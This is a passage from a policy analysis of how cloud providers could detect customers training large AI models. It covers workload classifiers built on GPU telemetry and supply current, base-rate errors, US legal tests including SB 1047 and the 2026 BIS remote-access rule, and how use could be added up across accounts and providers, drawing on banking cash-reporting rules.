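Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were tasks such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they took nine basic readings that are available without slowing the chip. Their classifier used 30 seconds of readings at a time. It correctly labelled 98.9% of training and mislabelled 3.06% of other work as training.

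Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

Both teams also disguised training as other work. Their classifiers still caught most of it, but did worse against some disguises that were not in the examples they had learned from. In the hardest case, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43% of the training. Gargiulo and Kulp's detected 48–88% in its hardest case, and at least 98% after they added a second test for the optimiser update. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%, which would delay a developer racing to finish a large model and increase its bill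 for renting chips.

Neither study went beyond a single machine with eight chips, and in most of the training they describe, a model learns from fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers, so this kind of training may look more like inference. The limited coverage of reinforcement learning could be a serious gap, since it may account for most of the computing behind a model like Beam.

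### Kimpson's supply-current experiment

A classifier needs examples of training runs, including any disguised ones the provider expects. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no such examples. The operator of a chip declares what work it will do, and an inspector records the chip's electric current during that work. Afterwards, the inspector raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from that recording. Kimpson had in mind international agreements in which the inspector does not trust the operator. In a cloud, the provider could act as the inspector and the customer as the operator.

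Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson trained a program on one set of declared recordings to score how unusual each new five-second window was, then set the alarm level so that only 5% of windows in a second declared set scored above it. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were above that level.

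The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five general ways. In a separate test, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting five seconds to four minutes among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. It raised no false alarms during text generation, but that period was too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 per hour. The test included no declared prompt reading.

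An alarm also proves only that the chip did something undeclared, not that anyone trained a model. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It reacted just as strongly to a run that carried out training steps but discarded every update.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on the recordings of declared work that make up its reference. Some mistakes in the reference would be obvious to any inspector. For example, when idle time was missing from both sets of recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

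Other mistakes can make a failing monitor appear to work perfectly. In one test, the program learned only from text generation, but Kimpson left idle time in the recordings that set the alarm level. The program scored idle time as so unusual that the alarm level rose above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 training bursts and raised no false alarms.

A dishonest operator could cause a similar failure by training while the inspector records. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

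A cloud provider could make its own reference recordings for widely used models, but it would have to rely on the customer for recordings of private software. It would also need to repeat the recordings, because a reference from about four minutes of text generation wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A customer that serves many models to a changing number of users would need a much larger reference, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

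No one has shown that the results for one chip also hold for a large cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, tests whether training can be detected from the power use of a whole data centre, but does so in a simulation.

### Why a small error rate produces many false flags

Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, and ten of them are training a model above the threshold. Its classifier has a 5% error rate, so it misses 5% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990:

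- correct flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false flags: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5
- share of flags that are correct: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) = 16%

If a provider has 99 customers whose computing the threshold doesn't cover for every one whose computing it does, a classifier that is 95% accurate for both groups will be wrong about five in every six customers it flags. This base-rate problem can make a classifier much less useful in practice than in the laboratory. When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled a run as training, it was right 97% of the time, but most of their runs were training. With the same error rates, its training labels would be right only 25% of the time for this provider.

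| Case | Customers checked | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate | 1,000 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's error rates | 1,000 | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| 1% error rate | 1,000 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 5% error rate, after screening by accelerator-hours | 100 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |

Judging by the last row, a provider could easily improve the classifier's results by first screening customers by their bills. If that leaves 100 customers, including all ten that matter, the same classifier's flags are correct about two-thirds of the time. Screening by the bill alone would flag all 100.

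The classifier is far better at clearing customers than at flagging them. Of the 941 customers it leaves unflagged in the first case, an average of only 0.5 are above the threshold.

This calculation makes classifiers look more accurate than they would be in practice, because it treats 5% as the error rate for a whole customer, while the experiments measured errors in windows of a few seconds. If the provider checked each customer once a week for 13 weeks, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 49% of the 990 customers at least once. The provider could instead flag a customer only if it appeared to be training for most of the period, which would remove random errors. But a customer whose unusual software resembles training would look that way every week, and nobody has measured how many such customers there are.

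The example also assumes that the classifier can tell training above the threshold from smaller training runs, but the real classifiers recognise training of any size. If 200 of the 990 customers were training smaller models, a classifier that recognised training perfectly would flag 210 customers, and fewer than 5% of them would be above the threshold. The provider would still need the number of operations to identify those customers.

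How much false flags matter depends on how the provider responds to a flag. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate could be too high if the provider reported flagged customers to a regulator. If the provider only asks each flagged customer a question, 59 questions among 1,000 large customers is manageable.

### Asking the customer

The provider could also ask customers about their workloads before trying to classify them. Heim and colleagues proposed that the provider list the types of cluster powerful enough to train the largest models, and verify the identity of anyone who wants one. The customer would then declare how it intended to use the cluster, or what kind of work each large job involved. The provider would check the declaration with automated classification and investigate unclear results.

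The check can be simple. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips and declares that it will use them to run a public chatbot. The provider would expect a lot of internet traffic, rising and falling with the number of users. If the chips run at a steady rate for weeks and little data enters or leaves the cluster, the provider has good reason to ask why. The customer may be generating private training data rather than training a model, but the EU also counts that computing toward its threshold.

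Coarse records are less useful when a customer trains and serves models on the same cluster, because the cluster has genuine public traffic even while part of it is used for training. The provider would need chip readings, or separate declarations for different groups of machines, to tell how much of the cluster was used for each purpose.

The approaches differ in what the provider has to collect and what it could learn about the customer.

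| Approach | Extra records | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration checked against coarse records | The customer's statement; the number, type and network connections of its chips; data entering and leaving the cluster | The purpose and timing of a project, and roughly how much the public uses a service |
| Classifier using chip readings | Nine readings per chip per second, and labelled examples for training the classifier | When each kind of work starts and stops, and possibly the type of model |
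| Comparison with recorded current | A declaration of every kind of work, reference recordings, and about 200,000 measurements per chip per second | All of the above, and possibly details of the model's design |

Coarse records add little to what the provider already has. Heim and colleagues note that providers measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. The declaration is new, however, and may be commercially sensitive if it describes an unannounced model.

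A provider that stored these readings could learn more about a customer's model than whether it was in training. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving, and they do exclude the customer's code, data and weights, but the Supercloud classifiers could identify a network's design from seven similar readings. Electric current may reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals of this kind to recover the design of neural networks and even their weights. The volume of data would also be a burden, since 10,000 chips would produce about 345 terabytes a day at Kimpson's sampling rate, with two bytes per measurement.

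Declarations also provide facts that none of these measurements can, such as which jobs belong to the same model, which number format the jobs used and which runs the developer discarded. Customers can lie in their declarations, but most developers above the EU threshold already have to notify the European Commission and have little reason to tell their cloud provider something different.

The base-rate problem is worst when looking for the few customers who lie. Suppose that nine of the ten customers above the threshold declare it and one does not. If the provider checked the other 991 with the 5% classifier, it would flag about 50, of whom at most one would be the undeclared customer. If it first used the bill to narrow the 1,000 customers to 100, as before, 91 would be left to check after the nine declarations. It would flag five or six of them, with a 95% chance of including the right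 one. A provider could reasonably question five or six customers, but it should not report them to a regulator on the classifier's result alone.

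## Three United States texts that make the provider the detector

What a provider should do about a large customer depends partly on what the law requires it to detect. Since 2024, three US texts have set different tests for cloud providers or data centre operators to apply, but only the third took effect. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that providers report foreign customers' large training runs when they knew about them. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, whose duties applied once a customer used enough computing to train a very large model. The third, the export rule of November 2026, depends on how much computing power Chinese and certain other companies can use at one time, largely regardless of what they use it for.

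### The 2024 proposal and the "knowledge" standard

Commerce's proposal covered American providers of infrastructure as a service, which rent out computing on which customers run their own software. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and find out who owned them. They would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" with abilities useful for cyberattacks, if they had "knowledge" of it. This duty would have extended to transactions that did not fit that description at first but later changed so that they did. Providers would also have had to obtain the same reports from their foreign resellers.

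Executive Order 14110, which called for the reports, provisionally defined the models by combining its two thresholds: more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. The Commerce Department could later replace this definition with its own.

The proposal took its definition of "knowledge" from export control law. Under that definition, a company has knowledge if it is certain that something is true or aware of a high probability that it is. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

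Under this standard, the reporting duty did not require a provider to monitor customers by adding up their accelerator-hours, reading chip counters or classifying workloads. But a provider could not ignore what its own staff had already seen. For example, a foreign developer might negotiate a contract for 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At the 16-bit peak, those chips could perform 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so a single training run would pass 10^26 at any utilisation above 22%. If the developer's engineers also asked for help with training software, the provider would struggle to deny that it knew of a high probability of such a run.

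A provider could much more easily overlook a customer who reached the same total through many small rentals, because it might never add them up. This is the main weakness of a knowledge standard. It spares customers from surveillance, but a provider that never totals its customers' use knows less and so has less to report. The rule against deliberate avoidance only partly fixes this, because a provider can have ordinary business reasons for not calculating a total nobody has requested.

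The words "could result", however, support a broader reporting duty. Any customer with a big enough cluster could train a large model on it, whatever the customer's plans. On a literal reading, a provider would therefore have knowledge as soon as it assigned the machines, and would have to report even companies that only run chatbots. A narrower reading would require some sign that the customer meant to train.

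Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that providers generally cannot see what customers run on rented machines, and should not have to look. The objection is right about a job's purpose but less so about its size, because a provider can calculate an upper limit on the size from the bill. The report would have had to include the estimated number of operations in the run, the expected start and end dates, the type of accelerator and the customer's measures for protecting the model's weights. A provider knows the type of accelerator but would have to ask the customer for most of the rest.

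Commerce never adopted the proposal. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require training reports. The part on identifying foreign customers rested on a separate order, which Trump signed in January 2021 and which the revocation did not affect.

### SB 1047 and "sufficient" resources

SB 1047 set a test that a provider could apply using its own records, instead of one that depended on what the provider knew. A cluster operator's duties applied when a customer "utilizes compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model", even if the customer was not foreign and did not train anything.

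Once a customer met this test, the operator had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check both again before each later use of that size
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, with the times
- be able to shut down the customer's models promptly

The operator also had to keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It did not have to report customers routinely or measure how many operations they performed.

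A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or a version of such a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill did not give a period over which the resources had to be sufficient, so the test has no fixed meaning. At 34% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about 34 days, 10,000 take 344 days, and even 1,000 would do it in a little over nine years.

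Counting operations over the length of each contract, the natural period to use, would miss some customers. For example, a customer might rent 20,000 H100s on a much larger cluster, one month at a time. Each month yields about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, so no single rental reaches 10^26, but the customer passes that total in the sixth month. The duty to repeat the checks would not help, because it applied only to further uses that were each large enough. To detect this customer, the operator would have to treat the renewals as one rental, which requires the earlier months' records.

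The cost condition made the test less stable. The bill calculated cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, as reasonably assessed by the developer. A run of 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation takes about 36 million B200-hours, so if the market price fell below about $2.75 an hour, the run would cost less than $100 million and could fall outside the bill.

The bill's definition of a cluster left another gap because, like the federal order, it covered only clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 24,000 H100s can perform less than half that, 4.7 × 10^19, at its 8-bit peak. Running at 34% of its 16-bit peak, it would still perform 10^26 operations in 143 days. Its operator would have had no duties under SB 1047, even though the developer's model would have been covered if the run cost enough.

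Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law based on size and cost could overlook smaller models used for risky purposes. The state's next AI safety law, SB 53, left out the duties on cluster operators.

### The rule in force since November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced American chips could often rent them abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had advised in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) announced that the new rule aimed to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. It also disclosed that the Treasury Department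 and the National Security Council had written it.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls renting indirectly, by requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips when a company has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre above the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. The rule also covers computing for customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed place, even if the customers themselves are headquartered elsewhere.

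"Knowledge" again has its export-control meaning, but here it concerns who will use the machines and how many, both of which a data centre operator can find out. A server manufacturer selling to an operator in Norway cannot see the operator's customers directly and has to ask about them, so the operator's customer list becomes evidence for everyone further up the supply chain. BIS requires both exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed places.

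In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) reminded chip exporters that the headquarters test already applied to the chips themselves, wherever the buyer wanted them sent. The November change requires operators to also apply the test to tenants who never take possession of a chip.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

BIS created TPP, a chip's peak rate multiplied by bit length, to decide which individual chips need an export licence. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 in both 16-bit format (989 × 16) and 8-bit format (1,979 × 8). If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. The H100 figure is consistent with a January rule on exports to China and Macau, in which BIS (2026) used a limit of 21,000 per chip and named Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100, as an example of a chip below it.

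Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP gives about 758 chips, or 95 machines with eight chips each. Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion per second) | TPP per chip | Chips at 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 300 |

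A rack can hold 72 GB200 chips, so four full racks are just below the threshold and a fifth passes it. The most that one organisation can reserve under AWS's Capacity Blocks is 2,048 H100s, which is 2.7 times the threshold.

This is a small amount of computing for training the largest models. At 34% utilisation, 758 H100s take 454 days to perform 10^25 operations. They take four and a half days to perform 10^23, the European Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model.

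The 15-month figure also assumes 16-bit training. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, while EU law counts them equally. A customer that trained in 8-bit format at the same utilisation would reach 10^25 operations in seven and a half months with the same TPP.

The low threshold makes more sense given that BIS wants to prevent "training or running" advanced models. Running a model takes less computing at any one time than training it. At 10% utilisation, 758 H100s could generate about 140 billion tokens a day from a model with 23.4 billion active parameters, the size of Reflection's Beam. The export rule includes this kind of use, which EU law leaves out of its count.

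### Reading the threshold from an allocation record

The threshold is a rate, so a monthly total of accelerator-hours cannot show whether a customer passed it. A customer using 750 H100s all month and one using 3,000 H100s for six hours a day both use 540,000 hours in 30 days. The first has 11.9 million TPP, just below the threshold, while the second has 47.5 million during those six hours. An allocation record or a bill with hourly rows would distinguish them.

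The operator also has to decide which machines to add together. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site has 6.3 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the rule applies. The operator therefore needs a record of how its sites work together, which bills and scheduler logs don't normally contain.

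Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves customers from the listed places. This may be sensible compliance, but it could also lower the count without reducing anyone's access. If the operator in the example disconnected its two sites, the customer would keep all 800 chips. Training one model across the two sites would be harder, but the customer could easily run a finished model at both.

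The total also depends on whether the operator adds different customers together. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing supplied to "an entity" and in another to computing supplied to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would have 15.8 million TPP in total but only 1.6 million each. Morrison Foerster's advice about separating groups of customers makes more sense if the total combines customers, and a cautious operator would combine them.

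BIS also covers "indirect" access, so machines rented to a reseller in a third country still count. The operator would have to ask the reseller who its customers are.

### Changes of use

An operator's licensing obligations can change after it buys the chips. If a data centre later begins to supply a significant volume of computing to a listed company, BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not that party took part in the original sale.

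Suppose the Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later agrees to rent 800 of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. The original sale may not have needed a licence, but the rental does. The operator can detect this with a check before it assigns the machines.

A change in ownership would be harder to notice. If a Chinese group bought one of the European customers, the customer would keep using the same machines and the allocation record would stay the same. Only an up-to-date record of the customer's ultimate parent would show that the computing now served a listed company. An operator that checks ownership only when it opens an account could miss the change for years.

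Operators that already had such customers when the rule took effect must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so an operator may want its old allocation records for a legal dispute, even though it does not need them to apply the threshold.

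### The recommender exception

The exception for "commercial recommender systems" is the only part of the rule that depends on what the customer does with the chips. A recommender system chooses which products, posts or videos to show each user. BIS exempts the kind that online retailers and social media companies use, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

An allocation record cannot show whether the exception applies. The operator could ask the customer for a declaration, but checking it would be difficult. The experiments on classifying workloads concentrated on telling training from inference, which does not separate recommenders from language models because companies train and run both. Recommenders often spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, so chip readings might distinguish some of them from language models. But developers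 have begun to build recommenders on the same transformer design as language models, which would make the readings more alike.

A large internet company may also do both kinds of work in one data centre. If a customer has 1,500 H100s and uses 900 for recommendations and 600 for a chatbot, the chatbot's share is 9.5 million TPP, below the threshold, while all the chips together come to 23.7 million. If the customer can move machines between the two jobs, an accurate declaration in March may be false by April, and the operator's allocation record would look the same in both months.

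### The same customers under all three tests

The table applies the three tests to five invented customers. Each is a Chinese company training or running models in an American provider's data centre abroad, and none of the work involves recommenders. The results for the first two tests assume that the texts had become law and applied to this data centre, that the federal order's provisional definition was used, and that training cost more than SB 1047's minimum. Utilisation is 34% for training and 10% for the chatbot.

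| Customer | Operations | 2024 proposal | SB 1047 | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for two years, training one model | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| 800 H100s for one week, training a small model | 1.6 × 10^23 | No | No | Yes |
| 24,000 H100s for 180 days, the whole cluster, training one model | 1.3 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
| 120,000 H100s for 40 days, training one model | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes, if the provider has knowledge | Yes | Yes |
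| 120,000 H100s for 40 days, running a chatbot | 4.1 × 10^25 | Only on the literal reading of "could result" | Yes | Yes |

The first customer passes the EU threshold without triggering any of the American tests. The second performs about a hundredth as many operations, but the operator still needs a licence because this customer has 100 more chips. The 24,000-chip customer passes 10^26 operations, but the condition on cluster size excludes it from both older tests.

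Of the three tests, only the export rule's can be applied without records of past usage. The operator needs to know which machines each customer has now, where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and which sites are linked. It can check all of this before it hands over the machines. To prove afterwards that a customer stayed below the threshold, the operator would need only a record of the customer's highest simultaneous allocation.

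SB 1047's test requires the same allocation record and the length of the rental. Those are enough to catch a customer with one long contract, but the operator also needs history to catch a customer that keeps renewing short ones. History mattered most for the 2024 proposal, because its threshold was a total of 10^26 operations, but its knowledge standard did not require providers to keep any. The proposal would have worked best for customers who told their provider what they were building.

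### Customers and chips outside the export rule

The export rule depends on ownership, so it has no effect on most developers. A company headquartered in France or the United States, with no parent in a listed place, can rent any number of chips without triggering it. The operator's location also matters, because although BIS describes the rule as covering data centres "wherever located", a licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore appears to fall outside the rule, because the chips never leave the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) lists among the bills on the way, would extend export controls to remote access itself.

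Other parts of US export control collect some of the missing information. For the chips it may now license for China and Macau, BIS requires applicants to list remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer must also have "know your customer" procedures to keep unauthorised users out. The November rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These reports could help BIS track where chips are, but a chip's location does not reveal who is renting it.

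These records don't cover chips already smuggled into data centres in China. Nanos and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that equals about a million H100s, or more than 1,000 times the rule's threshold. The owners can train models on these chips without renting from a provider that would check.

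## Adding up use across accounts and providers

Before a cloud provider can compare a customer's computing use with a threshold, it has to decide which accounts belong to that customer. The customer may also rent from other providers, whose records the first provider cannot see. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses US banking rules as a model for handling this, because banks have had to add up their customers' cash transactions for decades.

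### How banks add up cash

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and added an aggregation rule in 1987 to stop customers from avoiding reports by splitting their transactions. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains that a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank counts cash paid in and cash taken out separately.

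Suppose a shop owner deposits $4,000 in the morning, an employee deposits $4,000 for the shop at another branch, and the owner returns with $4,000 in the afternoon. The total is $12,000, so the bank must file a report if it knows that all three deposits were for the shop. The bank therefore needs to identify both the person making each deposit and the person or business the cash belongs to. The report includes names, addresses and taxpayer numbers.

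If the owner instead deposits $4,000 on each of three days, or at each of three banks on the same day, the rule does not require a report. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is a crime called structuring. Banks cannot detect it by addition alone, because each deposit looks ordinary and only the customer's purpose makes it different. Banks must file a separate suspicious activity report if transactions seem designed to avoid the $10,000 rule.

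According to Egan and Heim, few banks complied with the reporting rules before 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. The penalty led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers.

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports between the 2014 and 2023 fiscal years. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal, although GAO also found that agencies consider the reports useful. So many reports are filed partly because the threshold has not risen with inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and adjusting it would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

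GAO also found that some banks were unsure which transactions to combine, and some agencies said that large reports combining unrelated people were not useful. FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendations to clarify the rules and reduce the number of unused reports. Anthony (2026) goes further in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, arguing that the whole system of financial reporting doesn't work, though the figures in the title appear to cover more than cash reports.

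### From cash to computing

A cloud customer can divide its computing in several ways, most of which have an equivalent in banking.

| How the customer divides its use | Equivalent in banking | What the provider needs to add it up |
|---|---|---|
| Several accounts in one company's name | Several accounts at one bank | One customer number linked to every account |
| Accounts held by affiliated companies | Deposits by related businesses | Ownership records, and a rule on which companies to combine |
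| Machines rented through a reseller | A deposit made for someone else | The reseller's customer list |
| Several sites run by one provider | Several branches of one bank | Usage records that identify customers the same way at every site |
| Several providers | Several banks | Other providers' records |

The cases in the first four rows are manageable. Heim and colleagues considered it fairly straightforward to detect a training run spread over one provider's data centres, because the provider can see all of them. Providers already look for customers who pose as several people to get around a provider's terms of service.

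Adding up use across affiliates is harder because the provider has to know who owns each company. Egan and Heim proposed that providers collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, and the names of the directors and beneficial owners. They used FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it.

That definition could combine the use of companies that don't train models together. If one investor owned 30% of each of two rival developers, their combined use would not correspond to any model, much as the bank reports combined unrelated people. The definition could also miss companies that have different owners but train a model together.

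A cloud provider could keep one ownership record per customer and link every account to it, instead of repeating its ownership checks for each account, as long as it found out when the ownership changed. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed a similar approach for banks, which would stop collecting and verifying the same ownership information each time an existing business customer opens another account (Gayed, 2026, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*).

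A bank restarts its cash total from zero every business day, but a cloud provider has to carry its computing total forward because a training run lasts for months. The provider also usually has to estimate operations, whereas a bank can count dollars exactly. Banks can tell deposits from withdrawals, but providers cannot reliably separate training from running a finished model.

Splitting is also much less suspicious in computing. Large developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI openly rent from several providers, sometimes because no single one has enough chips. Using several providers does not change a developer's legal duties, since the EU counts all the computation behind a model wherever it took place. But it can prevent any one provider from noticing that the developer has passed the threshold.

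The banking rule offers no solution to this last problem. Depositing $4,000 at each of three banks produces no cash report, and FinCEN cannot add up transactions that nobody has reported.

### A customer with 40% at each of three providers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations without any provider noticing that the run has passed the 10^26 threshold. It rents 24,000 H100s from provider A for 57 days. At 34% utilisation, the chips perform 4 × 10^25 operations, or 40% of the threshold. The developer then copies its latest checkpoint to provider B, does the same amount of training there, and finishes at provider C. The whole run takes about 172 days.

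If each provider measures the customer's operations accurately, none of them sees more than 40% of the threshold, so even the warning at 50% that Egan and Heim suggested would not go off.

A cruder method, screening customers by their chips' peak output, would work better here. Each rental comes to about 33 million accelerator-hours, or nearly 1.2 × 10^26 operations at the 16-bit peak, so the provider would flag this customer without knowing about the other two rentals. But if the provider then checked the chips' counters, it would correctly find that the customer had performed only 4 × 10^25 operations, and might clear it. More accurate measurement reduces false alarms, but it also makes it easier to hide a run by splitting it.

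Heim and colleagues thought the threshold itself would discourage developers from splitting their computing across providers. They expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computation as the last. If lawmakers set the threshold just above existing models, the developer of a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers have that much capacity. This argument is good when a model is at ten times the threshold, but a model at 1.2 times the threshold needs only two providers. The argument also depends on lawmakers raising the threshold as models grow, which the EU has not done.

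Providers could close the gap in three main ways: by sending totals to a central body, reporting customers with a high rate of use, or accounting for all the computing at each site.

### Sending totals to a central body

A central body, such as a government agency, could add up each customer's use across all providers, but providers would have to report some customers below the 10^26 threshold. If they reported only customers above it, as banks report only cash totals above $10,000, the central body would miss the developer in the example.

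The reporting level depends on how many providers a customer might use. If a customer passes the threshold using no more than *n* providers, it must have used at least 1/*n* of the threshold at one of them:

reporting level = threshold ÷ maximum number of providers

For three providers, the reporting level is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. All three providers in the example would report the customer, and the body would calculate the correct total of 1.2 × 10^26. If the customer had divided its use less evenly, only one provider might report it, but the body could ask the others for their totals. To catch a customer that used ten providers, the level would have to be 10^25 operations.

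The body also has to choose the period each total covers. If it reset the totals every January, a developer could begin its 172-day run on 7 October and do half of it in each calendar year. The body would record 6 × 10^25 operations for each year and fail to detect that the run had passed the threshold, even with perfect reports from all three providers. A rolling total over the previous 12 months would detect it.

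Matching customers across providers would be difficult. US taxpayer numbers help FinCEN match people and businesses, but a developer could rent from each cloud provider through a subsidiary in a different country. The central body would need ownership records to connect the subsidiaries. It would also need to avoid counting resold machines twice when both the owner and the reseller report them.

Providers could instead compare records with one another, but Egan and Heim warned that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing them. They noted that US authorities have allowed companies to share information about cybersecurity threats, and recommended official guidance on doing the same for computing. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without revealing the rest. In its basic form, this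 would identify shared customers but would not add up their use.

Future hardware might be able to add up the operations without a central register. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. These processors could combine their readings and certify that a model's training had stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. The total would be for the model, as the law requires, rather than for the customer. But nobody has built such a system, and it would miss any training on chips without the extra processor.

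### Reporting a high rate of use

Heim and colleagues wanted providers to track a customer's rate of use as well as its total, because a customer at 40% of the threshold may be computing fast enough to reach 100% if it stays with the same provider.

They did not say how high the rate should be. One way to set it is to choose a period and flag any customer that could reach the threshold within it:

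rate = threshold ÷ period

The table shows the number of H100s at which a provider would flag a customer for the 10^26 threshold, assuming 34% utilisation. The last column is for a developer that uses 8,000 H100s at each of the three providers at once and finishes in the same 172 days.

| Period | H100s that trigger a flag | 24,000 at one provider at a time | 8,000 at each of three providers |
|---|---|---|---|
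| 90 days | 38,200 | Missed | Missed |
| 180 days | 19,100 | Flagged | Missed |
| 365 days | 9,400 | Flagged | Missed |

With a period of 180 days, provider A could flag the developer on the first day of the rental, before any significant training. This is a major advantage over a total, which shows a crossing only after it has happened. Like a capacity threshold, the trigger also needs no record of past use.

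A developer can lower its rate of use at each provider by using several at once. To catch the 8,000-chip rentals, a provider would need to add up use over about 430 days. Training one model across three providers is slower and harder, because the chips have to exchange updates over much longer distances. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that better methods of distributed training could let separate sites with around 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. A provider might notice unusually heavy traffic between its cluster and another provider's.

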